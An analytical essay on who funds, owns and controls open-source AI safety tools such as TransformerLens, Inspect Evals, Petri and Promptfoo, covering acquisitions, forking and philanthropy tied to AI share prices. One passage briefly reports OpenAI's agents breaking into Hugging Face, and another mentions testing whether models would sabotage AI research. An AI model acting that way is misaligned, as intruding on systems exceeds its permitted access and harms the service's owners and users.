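The larger total is what companies would spend if open-source software did not exist and each company separately wrote its own copy of every package it uses. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that companies would not do this, because somebody would write each program once and sell it to the rest. Hoffmann and his co-authors considered this case in an appendix, where a single firm recreates each package and charges for it, and put the value at $177 million. Their headline claim was that companies would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. Whitacre estimates that, by the appendix's method, spending would rise only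 from $3.4 trillion to $3.400177 trillion.

Whitacre is right about the 3.5 figure, which holds only if nobody can buy software from anybody else. But his preferred figure of $177 million is about 4 per cent of what it would cost to write the code, so a firm that collected it once would never recover its investment. A price can also be far below the benefit, as with tap water, for which people would pay much more before they went without it. The $177 million is at best a measure of what companies would pay in a competitive market, while the $8.8 trillion is closer to a ceiling on what they would lose without the software.

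The estimates also vary with their assumptions. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, from the Linux Foundation, puts the value to users at between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion. The foundation sponsored the Harvard research and supports open-source projects, so it has an interest in large numbers.

The same arithmetic greatly overstates the value of a safety tool. Suppose that TransformerLens would cost $1 million to write from scratch (an invented figure) and that the owners of 500 repositories would each have to write their own. The library would then be worth $500 million. But most of them would share the cost of writing one, use a cruder library or choose a different research question. Apollo Research already had its own evaluation framework when it switched to Inspect, so it gained only the difference in value between the two, less the weeks of work it expected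 to spend moving its tests. It also worried that outside maintainers might not prioritize the features it needed, and having to wait for changes makes a shared tool less valuable to a user.

Neither total is much use for estimating maintenance. As *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out, COCOMO takes no account of maintenance or of a program's history, and valuations based on lines of code miss non-technical work. A program that nobody has touched for three years would cost the same to rewrite as an identical one with two full-time maintainers. Worse, a maintainer who deletes 10,000 unnecessary lines lowers the package's estimated value.

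Coding agents make rewriting cost an even poorer guide. The Harvard estimate describes software as it stood at the end of 2020, when programmers wrote nearly all of it by hand. Agents have since reduced the cost of producing a first version, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that somebody must still choose the code, adapt it, verify it and keep it working. Verification may account for most of the value of a test of dangerous capabilities. An agent could probably produce a plausible copy of a hacking test in an afternoon, but a government would still want to know whether the copy's scores were right.

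The Decoder's *Study*, a news article on the Harvard paper, reports that the most productive 5 per cent of developers, nearly 3,000 people, produced 96 per cent of the value. If safety tools are similar, a funder would need to keep only a small number of people in their jobs, so the shortfall could be quite modest even if the tools' total value is enormous.

### Measuring the gap

The Inspect Evals team wanted an extra $50,000 a quarter, or $200,000 a year. As a rough estimate, if 30 safety tools were each short by that much, the total shortfall would be $6 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026. The 30 is a guess, since nobody has counted the safety tools, let alone surveyed their budgets.

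The evidence is also skewed, because projects tend to publish their finances when they need money, which makes the field look poorer than it is. NVIDIA, for example, has no reason to ask the public to support garak. Arcadia and Meyer also wrote their appeals to persuade, although both gave figures that a donor could question. Other biases make the shortfall look smaller. Maintainers who give up quietly publish no appeal, Meyer's low pay hid part of the cost of TransformerLens, and the $6 million figure leaves out the computing bills of hosted services.

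A better estimate would compare the value of one more maintainer with her cost. Part of that comparison is possible for Inspect Evals. A full-time maintainer works about 37.5 hours a week. If 15 teams each spend two and a half hours a week checking or repairing tests that she could check once for all of them, she saves as many hours as she works. If their engineers cost about as much as she does, the savings cover her cost, before counting any benefit to the public. If each team loses only half an hour a week, the savings don't cover it. Arcadia's users complained about duplicated checks, but nobody has published how many hours they lost.

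Researchers have tried something similar for open-source software in general. The "underproduction" model in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* compares how much maintenance a package gets with how much people use it. A heavily used package that gets little maintenance is a candidate for more money. The toolkit warns that the results are correlations, that quality is hard to measure and that data on use are scarce. Download counts are a poor substitute for those data, because automated systems may download the same package thousands of times for one team, and a government institute could run a private copy that the counts miss.

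The effect of extra funding on Inspect Evals could be studied without a new survey, because the project's bug reports and code reviews are public and dated. The team expected to have 1.2 FTE in autumn 2025, and the donations were supposed to raise that to about 3.0. Researchers could compare response times, unresolved bugs and corrected scores before and after the money arrived. Little change would suggest that the extra staff were worth less than Arcadia thought. A clear improvement would support Hobbhahn's view, though the analysis would have to allow for the rise in users over the same period.

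Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database, which could show how much goes to organisations that make tools. Measuring how much reaches maintenance would require recipients of general support to report what share of it they spend on reviewing code and fixing bugs. Companies and government institutes would have to do the same for staff who maintain tools as part of another job. Foundations would also have to publish the maintenance proposals they rejected, with their reasons, because a list of grants doesn't show whether an unfunded tool's maintainers were turned down or never applied.

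Even complete accounts would leave out the benefit to people who never use the tools. Estimating that benefit would require tracing what developers and governments did with the test results.

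## Who controls a tool after a company buys it or gives it away

In 2026, companies bought, agreed to buy or gave away several AI tools and some of the software they run on. Hugging Face took on the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on ordinary computers, in February. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March, Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs in May, and NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face in September. The open-source code remains free to download. But government testers also need to know whether an owner that sells models or chips can bias the results, and they can learn little about that from the licence.

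### What a licence secures

A new owner can publish later versions of a tool on stricter terms, but people keep their rights under the old licence to the versions already released, including the right to fork them. The licence doesn't require anyone to keep working on the tool, so a company could hire both maintainers of a library and give them other jobs without breaking its terms. The owner also decides what goes into the tool and normally keeps its name, so anyone who forks it has to choose a new name and persuade users to switch, while the usual installation command still installs the owner's version. The owner also controls any service it runs on its own computers, such as a website that stores models, even if all the code behind it is public.

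Companies that buy open-source developers are paying for things other than the open code, such as the staff, because the code is already free. NVIDIA is paying $11.9 billion for Hugging Face and about $1 billion more in equity to keep its staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

### Petri leaves Anthropic

Anthropic said it gave Petri away partly to help keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that people would see its results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outsiders have reason to doubt a developer that tests its own models with its own tool. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on Petri when it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic compared the transfer to when it gave the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard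 for connecting models to other software.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that Anthropic has given up direct control. It can no longer remove a test that embarrasses Claude without persuading Meridian. That is a real concession, but Anthropic could still have influence through money. Its announcement names neither Meridian's funders nor its board. If Anthropic paid most of Meridian's bills, the staff might hesitate to make a change that made Claude look worse. If several governments and rival developers paid, the staff would have less to fear from any one funder. The Linux Foundation has many corporate members and publishes who they are, so the comparison with it is generous until Meridian's finances are equally well known.

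Petri still reflected Anthropic's judgements about bad behaviour after it moved to Meridian. Anthropic's fellowship programme produced the tool, including the original seed instructions and the list of traits that the judge model scores. Meridian can replace both, but someone who distrusted Anthropic's judgements in April had the same reason to distrust Petri's scores in June. Users can at least read the seed instructions and write their own, which they could not do with a private test.

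### Promptfoo joins OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, an independent supplier of tests for AI models, including OpenAI's own. It said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and continue the open-source project. OpenAI did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026).

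Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting models from many developers. D'Angelo, posting on the forum Hacker News as dangelosaurus, added that the team would keep the same licence, review outsiders' code and publish new releases. The founders stated these intentions when all 23 people on their team were about to join OpenAI.

The purchase appears to have gone through, since Promptfoo's repository now carries a notice that it is part of OpenAI. The licence is still MIT, and work seems to have continued. One copy of the repository with that notice records 8,187 changes, and another copy with the notice, in somebody else's account, records 8,699. So programmers probably made about 500 changes after the notice went up. This is weak evidence that the project is healthy, because an automatic update counts the same as a new test, the owner of the other account may have added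 some of the changes, and the totals don't show how many came from outside OpenAI.

OpenAI could also keep every promise while the tool became less impartial. For example, Promptfoo could support each new OpenAI model on the day of release and each new Claude model three weeks later, and it would still support both. Or OpenAI could offer the best new attacks to Frontier's customers first.

Before the sale, Promptfoo had a commercial reason to treat model developers equally, because a bank choosing between two models would pay for a fair comparison. OpenAI has some of that incentive too, since businesses won't trust a biased scanner for long, but it would also like the bank to choose its model.

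### Open code and concentrated control at llama.cpp

The most detailed evidence about control comes from llama.cpp, which is not a safety tool but has a history similar to that of some safety tools. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 and that June founded a company, ggml.ai, to support it, with money from Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In February 2026 he and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face. The code stayed under the MIT licence.

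For *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) collected 7,681 changes that the project had accepted up to March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files involved, for example separating code for particular chips from code for particular models. They then classified each contributor as belonging to the core team, a company or neither, using the project's membership list, email addresses and the employers named in people's profiles. They also read announcements, blogs and developer discussions to work out why companies took part.

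Individual contributors' share of accepted changes fell from about 65 per cent in the project's earliest quarters to about 30 per cent by 2026. Companies and the core team made up most of the difference. Chip makers concentrated on code that helped their own products. By 2026 NVIDIA was making about half the changes to the code for Vulkan, which is meant to let programs use any manufacturer's graphics chips. One of its changes added support for a feature that works only on NVIDIA hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers could follow.

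Companies that make models contributed much less. Among 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each, the median number of changes from the model's owner was zero. The core team and contributors of unknown affiliation made most of the changes.

Hugging Face gained influence by making itself the easiest source of models. Its staff contributed a script that converts models from Hugging Face's format to llama.cpp's, and a feature that downloads models directly from Hugging Face's site. Users can get models elsewhere, but most presumably take the easy route. Lee and colleagues conclude that a project can remain open while a few companies come to control how people use it in practice.

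The study supports that conclusion better than any claim about the acquisition. The individual contributors' share had been falling for years before Hugging Face took on the team, and only about a month of the data comes from after that. Lee and colleagues also kept Gerganov's team in the "core" category after it joined Hugging Face. This sensibly separates the team from Hugging Face's other contributors, but the figures therefore don't show the change of employer as a gain for the company.

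Individuals' share of changes can also fall without individuals leaving. If they made 65 of 100 changes in one quarter and 300 of 1,000 in a later one, their share would fall from 65% to 30% while the number of changes they made more than quadrupled. A project to which companies contribute a lot of labour will look more concentrated by this measure, even though it has more maintainers than before.

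The finding about defaults applies most directly to safety tools. Petri's users can choose any judge model and write new seeds, but many will run the ones that come with it. An owner who chose those defaults could affect a large share of published results even if all the code stayed open.

### NVIDIA's offer for Hugging Face

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face could affect more safety tools than the other three transfers together. TransformerLens loads its models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, and researchers in the field use the site to find models and share data. The price was $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). NVIDIA will probably earn its return by selling chips, which are a complement to open models. A strong open-source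 ecosystem keeps more of the market tied to its hardware (Fortune, 2026).

Huang, who runs NVIDIA, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder. Developers could choose their models, software, cloud services and chips, and would not need NVIDIA's computers to use the platform. His announcement includes no outside board, penalty or contract with users that would hold NVIDIA to these promises.

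The promises also leave NVIDIA room to favor its own products. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that it could make models run fastest on its own chips. A researcher using AMD's chips would still have access to everything, but the software would be slower. Huang also said NVIDIA could help improve model evaluation. NVIDIA has released more than 500 models on the site, so it would be helping to evaluate its own products and its competitors'.

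In 2025 Hugging Face had turned down a much smaller deal, a $500 million investment from NVIDIA at a valuation of $7 billion, which would have bought a stake of about 7 per cent. Lee and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that the company did not want a dominant investor who could influence its decisions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to Lilly (2026) in *It's Official*.

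NVIDIA already held some shares in Hugging Face. It had invested in 2023 alongside Google and Salesforce, as Outlook Business reports, and AMD, Intel and Amazon joined the same round. Because its investors included so many rivals, Hugging Face had little reason to favour one of them.

Delangue now says he will run an "independently neutral platform" inside NVIDIA, according to DW. He may well mean it, but he worried earlier that a 7 per cent shareholder could influence Hugging Face's decisions, and if so, a sole owner certainly can.

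NVIDIA's deal for Hugging Face had not closed by late November 2026, and NVIDIA expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials were asking whether it would give NVIDIA control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. They had also examined NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. In that case too, specialists worried about access and NVIDIA pledged to maintain access, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*

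Huang's announcement includes no means of enforcement, but regulators could make NVIDIA accept binding conditions or go to court to stop the purchase. Regulatory pressure has worked before. In February 2022, NVIDIA abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm, citing "significant regulatory challenges" (NVIDIA, 2022), and lost a $1.25 billion prepayment. However, the Justice Department may take no action over Hugging Face, and competition officials would be more interested in harm to AMD than in whether an interpretability library keeps working.

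Events in November showed how much an unenforced pledge depends on the person who made it. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Huang resigned, and Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI whoever led NVIDIA. NVIDIA soon reinstated Huang, but until then it was run by an interim chief executive who had not written the pledges. After Huang's return, The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* still listed the Justice Department's review.

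If the sale goes through, NVIDIA will also employ llama.cpp's core team. It would then be a leading contributor to the Vulkan code and also employ people who decide which contributions to accept. Hugging Face's purchase of ggml.ai looked fairly harmless to rival chip makers because Hugging Face did not sell chips. The developers who accepted that arrangement in February had no say over who would buy Hugging Face seven months later.

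### When users can afford to leave

People who aren't worried about corporate owners often point out that users can fork the code. An owner should be less likely to mistreat users if it expects them to respond by leaving with a working copy.

Two well-known cases outside AI show that the threat can be real. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a program for setting up cloud computing services, to restrict competitors. Companies that had built businesses around Terraform backed a fork, OpenTofu. In March 2024 the company behind the Redis database restricted its licence too, and Amazon, Google and Oracle soon backed a fork called Valkey. The Linux Foundation took in both forks. Redis offered an open-source licence again in 2025, but HashiCorp did not reverse its change.

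These forks lasted because rich companies had a commercial reason to pay for them. The licence changes that triggered them also angered users all at once, which gave them a clear moment to organise. Users get no such moment when an owner keeps the MIT licence but slowly neglects the tool.

Forking has the same free-rider problem as maintenance. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten organisations use a tool and each loses 30 thousand dollars a year because its owner ignores their needs. A fork would need one maintainer, who would cost 150 thousand a year. The users would save money by sharing that cost, since together they lose 300 thousand, but none of them will spend 150 thousand alone to save 30 thousand. The owner can keep ignoring them until they organise or one user's loss exceeds the maintainer's salary. A cloud company that stood to lose 5 million, for example, could pay for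 a fork alone.

This suggests that Promptfoo's users are fairly well protected. If OpenAI began to favour its own models, Anthropic, Google or many of the large businesses that use Promptfoo could easily afford a fork. But a fork run by Anthropic could favour Anthropic's models in the same way. Users of TransformerLens have much less protection, since they are mostly researchers and struggled to pay for one maintainer even when no owner was acting against their interests. Petri's users are probably somewhere in between, since at least one government institute needs it.

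Hugging Face is harder to fork than any of these tools. Anyone can copy its open-source libraries, but a rival would also have to host a good part of its 3 million models and persuade many of its 18 million users to move. NVIDIA's competitors are the companies most likely to pay for that. The Indian Express notes that they already have some reason to rely on the site less.

Valkey and OpenTofu can't show how often the threat of a fork works, because an owner who backs down early leaves no fork to study and most people have forgotten the forks that failed. But the two cases suggest that the threat is strongest where users have money, and several safety tools have few such users.

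### When a buyer keeps a project going

Supporters of these acquisitions can reply that an independent tool is of little use if nobody maintains it. This defence is strongest for llama.cpp. The first version was an experiment that Gerganov "hacked in an evening", according to the original instructions quoted in Willison's *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026). It grew to support 17 kinds of hardware and more than 100 families of models. Lee and colleagues, who worry about the acquisition, agree that ggml.ai had no clear business model and that its investors had given it time to work but not a lasting institution.

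Hugging Face could offer the llama.cpp team salaries. In *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), the company wrote that "Not much" would change for the project and promised that the team would still spend all its time on llama.cpp. An independent llama.cpp with nobody to review code would have served its users worse. TransformerLens stayed independent, and its maintainer had to ask donors for $5,000 a month.

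The defence is weaker for the other two purchases, because neither company seems to have been close to shutting down. Promptfoo had paying customers and venture capital, and Hugging Face had annualised revenue of about $150 million. But venture investors normally expect to get their money back through a sale or a stock market listing, so without these buyers, the companies might have been sold to others rather than staying independent permanently. A user who wants a tool to stay neutral may have reason to worry when it first takes venture capital, before anyone buys it.

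How much loss of independence users should accept also depends on the tool. If a scanner's owner neglects a rival's product, customers who use that product have a good chance of noticing, so a modest loss is reasonable if it keeps the scanner maintained. The same loss would do more damage to an auditing tool like Petri that scores deception. Users have less to check its scores against, because there is no agreed right answer, and they use it largely to get a judgement they can trust.

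### Records before and after

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement with public records. Release dates, accepted changes and review times are available for most open-source projects, and Lee and colleagues have shown how to link them to employers.

| Tool | What to compare before and after the transfer | What would suggest an owner's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Who writes accepted changes and new seeds | Anthropic's staff still write most of them |
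| Promptfoo | Days between a model's release and support for it | OpenAI's models gain an advantage over rivals' |
| llama.cpp | Review times for code from different chip makers | Code for the owner's chips gets faster reviews |
| Transformers | Speed of each version on NVIDIA's and AMD's chips | The gap widens for no technical reason |

Projects change for reasons other than a purchase, so simply comparing a project before and after its sale would mislead. Suppose outsiders' share of accepted changes fell from 40 to 30 per cent after a purchase. If it fell from 40 to 32 per cent at similar unsold projects over the same period, the purchase would explain only about two of the ten points. Studying llama.cpp for another year or two would help, but Hugging Face's own sale may make it hard to separate its effect from its buyer's.

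Records of the code alone would not show who controls Petri. Meridian would also have to name its funders and board members and publish any agreement with Anthropic about the tool.

The MIT licence allows a more direct test of bias, because versions from before a sale remain available. Researchers could run Promptfoo's last release before the purchase and its latest release on the same open-weight models, including some from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models did better against their rivals in the newer release, the cause would have to be a change in the tool, since the models' files would be the same. Anyone could then read the code to see whether the change corrected an error or favoured OpenAI.

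## Whether philanthropic money is independent of AI company valuations

A tool that no AI company owns can still depend on AI companies' share prices if the donors who pay for its upkeep owe their wealth to those shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its staff rich on paper, and safety groups hope to receive some of that money.

### Who gives, and how they choose

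Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reports that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026.

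The table gives rough estimates for AI safety alone, based on public grant records and the funders' own statements. Some 2026 figures are extrapolated from part of the year, and some money may be counted twice because these funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Staff, mostly after their own research |
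| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Staff, who mainly advise large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | The foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Staff of a Swiss nonprofit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Recommenders who review applications |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Individual regrantors and donors |

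None of these funders appears to have a standing programme for maintaining shared software, though their general grants can cover it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists the hacking test Cybench as one of its successes, but the grant it describes was for creating the test.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The blogger thezvi (2025), one of its recommenders, describes his approach in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He says he had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb. He saw the most value in groups that influence AI policy at companies and governments, and in unorthodox technical research. He would probably give low priority to a library's compatibility fixes, though other recommenders have other priorities. He warns that donors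 who only rescue projects in trouble reward people for putting their best work at risk.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, which is about the right size for one maintainer. But it now gives only about $3 million a year, and a reorganisation may delay its payments. Manifund's regrantors can act within days, and 13 of them gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund. Regrantors have the clearest record of paying for upkeep, since they helped rescue both Inspect Evals and TransformerLens.

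Lightcone Commons, a newer fund, expects to give $20 million in 2026 using SFF's method, with four rounds a year and a shorter application. Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion.

### From share price to grant

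Several of these donors have owned part of an AI company for years. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) took part, according to the company's announcement. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates that this stake was worth about $220 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and when employees donate shares, the company adds to their donations.

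Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so giving should rise after a listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. But most earlier holders cannot sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the founders must wait up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not listed and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The new wealth is therefore unlikely to fund a library that needs a grant this winter.

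The value of the pledges changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). On 3 December they closed at $121.04, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). At these prices, the founders' pledge, valued at $112 billion at the offer price, was worth about $100 billion at the low and $163 billion eight days later. The difference of about $63 billion is roughly eight times what Coefficient has given away since 2014.

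Larger falls are quite likely. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest listings ever. At more than half of those companies, the share price fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in the first year of trading.

Giving can also rise before anyone sells a share. By late summer 2026, when neither company had listed, Coefficient had spent more than twice as much as it had by the same point in 2025. Berger said in July that Coefficient wanted "to spend faster" partly because so much new money was coming. If that money never arrives, foundations that brought their spending forward will have less left for later years.

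The same boom makes programmers more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million in shares from each employee who had been there at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. At $5,000 a month, Bryce Meyer would have needed 33 years of maintaining TransformerLens to earn $2 million. Berger says government AI institutes have also had trouble keeping staff.

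Higher pay can cancel out higher giving. For example, a hypothetical fund with $600,000 a year can employ four maintainers at $150,000 each. If a boom doubles both the fund and the salary it must offer, it can still employ only four. If a fall in share prices then halves the fund while salaries stay at $300,000, it can keep only two. Salaries might fall too, since much of the pay at an AI company comes as shares, but a maintainer who has already left for a company may not come back.

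### Berger's $40 billion

In his September interview with Smith, Berger said that American philanthropy could gain about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public and their donors spent 10 per cent of their assets annually. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give. The figure assumes roughly $400 billion set aside for charity and rests on Ransohoff's model, which starts from the two companies' valuations and their owners' pledges.

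Only one of the two listings has happened, and the spending rate is a guess. At 5 per cent, the usual minimum payout for an American private foundation, the same assets would provide $20 billion a year. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. His percentage seems to refer to everything they own, not to money already pledged, so the dollar estimate is probably too low. But he also expects many to use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger replies that such funds pay out about 20 per cent a year on average.

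Reich also thinks the projection could be too low, since anyone who expects AI to bring either catastrophe or abundance within ten years has a good reason to give now.

The valuations are just as uncertain. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more but lowered its target to $1.25 trillion when investor demand disappointed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At the lower target, the foundation's 26 per cent stake would be worth $39 billion less, before any dilution. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic.

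The size of the windfall hardly matters for the tools, though, because their shortfall was roughly estimated at $6 million a year. If Berger's figure were 20 times too high, the remaining $2 billion would still be more than 300 times that. The tools' upkeep depends on whether any of these donors wants to pay for it, in a good year or a bad one.

### Whether scrutiny depends on valuations

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (The Next Web), argues that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

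The Redwood example is better evidence of dependence on Coefficient than of dependence on AI valuations. Redwood got its grant a year before Anthropic listed, from a funder whose main fortune came from Facebook. Facebook's parent, Meta, is now an AI company too, so that fortune may also depend partly on AI valuations. Much scrutiny is also funded without philanthropy; the British government, for example, pays for Inspect. Stan's claim is more plausible as a forecast about the next wave of donations than as a description of the money that paid for Redwood.

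If philanthropic funding comes to depend on AI company valuations, it would tend to grow as the need for safety tools grows. Valuations rise when people expect AI to be widely used and powerful, which is also when there are more models to test and more harm to prevent. A donor base that grows with the industry is better than one that stays the same size while the industry grows tenfold. But funding would also shrink when share prices fall, while existing models would still be in use and the tools' software dependencies would still break. Companies short of cash may even cut their own safety staff, so the public tools could be needed more in a slump.

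Owning shares in an AI company doesn't mean that a donor will interfere. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. This removes the motive of private gain, but the nonprofit's wealth presumably still rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation.

### Volatility, concentration and influence

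An unstable income, reliance on one donor and biased results are separate problems, though critics of AI philanthropy often treat them as one. Suppose a hundred Anthropic employees each gave a tool $2,000 a year. No single donor could close the tool by leaving, but a collapse in Anthropic's share price would make all hundred poorer at once. If one person with a fortune in government bonds gave the whole $200,000, the money would survive the crash, but the tool would lose all of it if she changed her mind. Nobody would know in either case whether the donors had affected the results.

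AI safety seems to be growing less dependent on its largest funder, Coefficient. By the rough estimates above, with a few smaller funds added, Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. But about two-fifths of the growth outside Coefficient comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is in OpenAI shares, so part of this shift makes AI safety funding more dependent on AI company valuations.

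The number of funds also exaggerates the number of independent donors. Lightcone Commons got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. A tool with grants from Lightcone, SFF and Coefficient would have three funders but might get most of its money from two fortunes. Reich expects funding to become concentrated again as new donors give through organisations like Coefficient. These donors want to be effective and to spend their money in their own lifetimes without hiring a large staff, and handing it to such an organisation is the easiest way to do that. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient's advice.

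Influence depends on the donor. Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the company's votes, so a gift from them to an auditing tool would be hard to distinguish from company money. Moskovitz's former stake is a weaker reason for suspicion. If it did sway anyone, it could bias them against OpenAI, whose agents Redwood investigated, as well as in favour of Anthropic.

A donor is more likely to affect which tests exist than what a given test finds, because anyone can read an open tool's code and rerun it, but nobody can inspect a test that the donor chose not to fund. In 2023 three Manifund regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which later tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Two of the three, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic. They deserve credit for helping to set up an outside check on their own employer, but their role also gave people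 inside the company a say in which outside checks would exist.

### What donors do about it

Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source. Coefficient points out that this can work as an unofficial matching offer, because a dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures add about a dollar. Coefficient has also occasionally made formal one-to-one matching offers.

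A limit like this protects a grantee from a single funder's change of mind, but it can make volatility worse. Suppose a tool needs $200,000 a year and takes no more than half of its funding from Coefficient. If other donors give $100,000, Coefficient can match it, and the tool is fully funded. If a market fall then reduces the other donors' gifts to $50,000, Coefficient must also cut its grant to $50,000, even if it is willing to give more. The tool loses $100,000, twice what the other donors withdrew. A limit that the grantee could suspend for a year would avoid this.

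Coefficient has also had some success recruiting other donors. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna says that over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from people other than her and Moskovitz. That is about a fifth of the total across all causes. But donors who all take advice from the same staff will tend to miss the same things. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see the rising value of technical safety work, and it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, was already paying for some of it. That fund is better evidence of independent judgement than the $200 million, because it paid for work whose value Coefficient had been slow to see.

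Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people. Manifund's regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first $2,500 in 2023 and paid Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of independent research, during which he released SAELens. Neuronpedia later received money from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and at least one AI company, through an OpenAI grant programme.

Manifund's own measure of success is less convincing. It calculates that its early grants of $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group, are now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting. It counts later funding as a return on those grants, and most of that value comes from a $160 million grant by Coefficient. So Manifund is judging its independent regrantors largely by whether the dominant funder later agreed with them. It also picked this example because the grants turned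 out well. A fairer test would compare all the projects it funded with similar ones it turned down.

For 2026, Manifund wants at least $2 million and ideally $5 million for regrantors, and it is asking regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets. This would bring in people who understand the tools and can approve a maintainer's salary within days. It would also make regranting depend more on AI share prices than it did when others provided the money.

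### Following the grants through a fall

The dip of November 2026 can't show whether donations to the tools fall when valuations do, because it lasted only a few days and most Anthropic shareholders were not allowed to sell. A useful test would need a fall that lasted a year or more, after the restrictions on selling end in 2027. Researchers could prepare by listing the main safety tools, who pays for each and how much of each donor's wealth is in AI companies.

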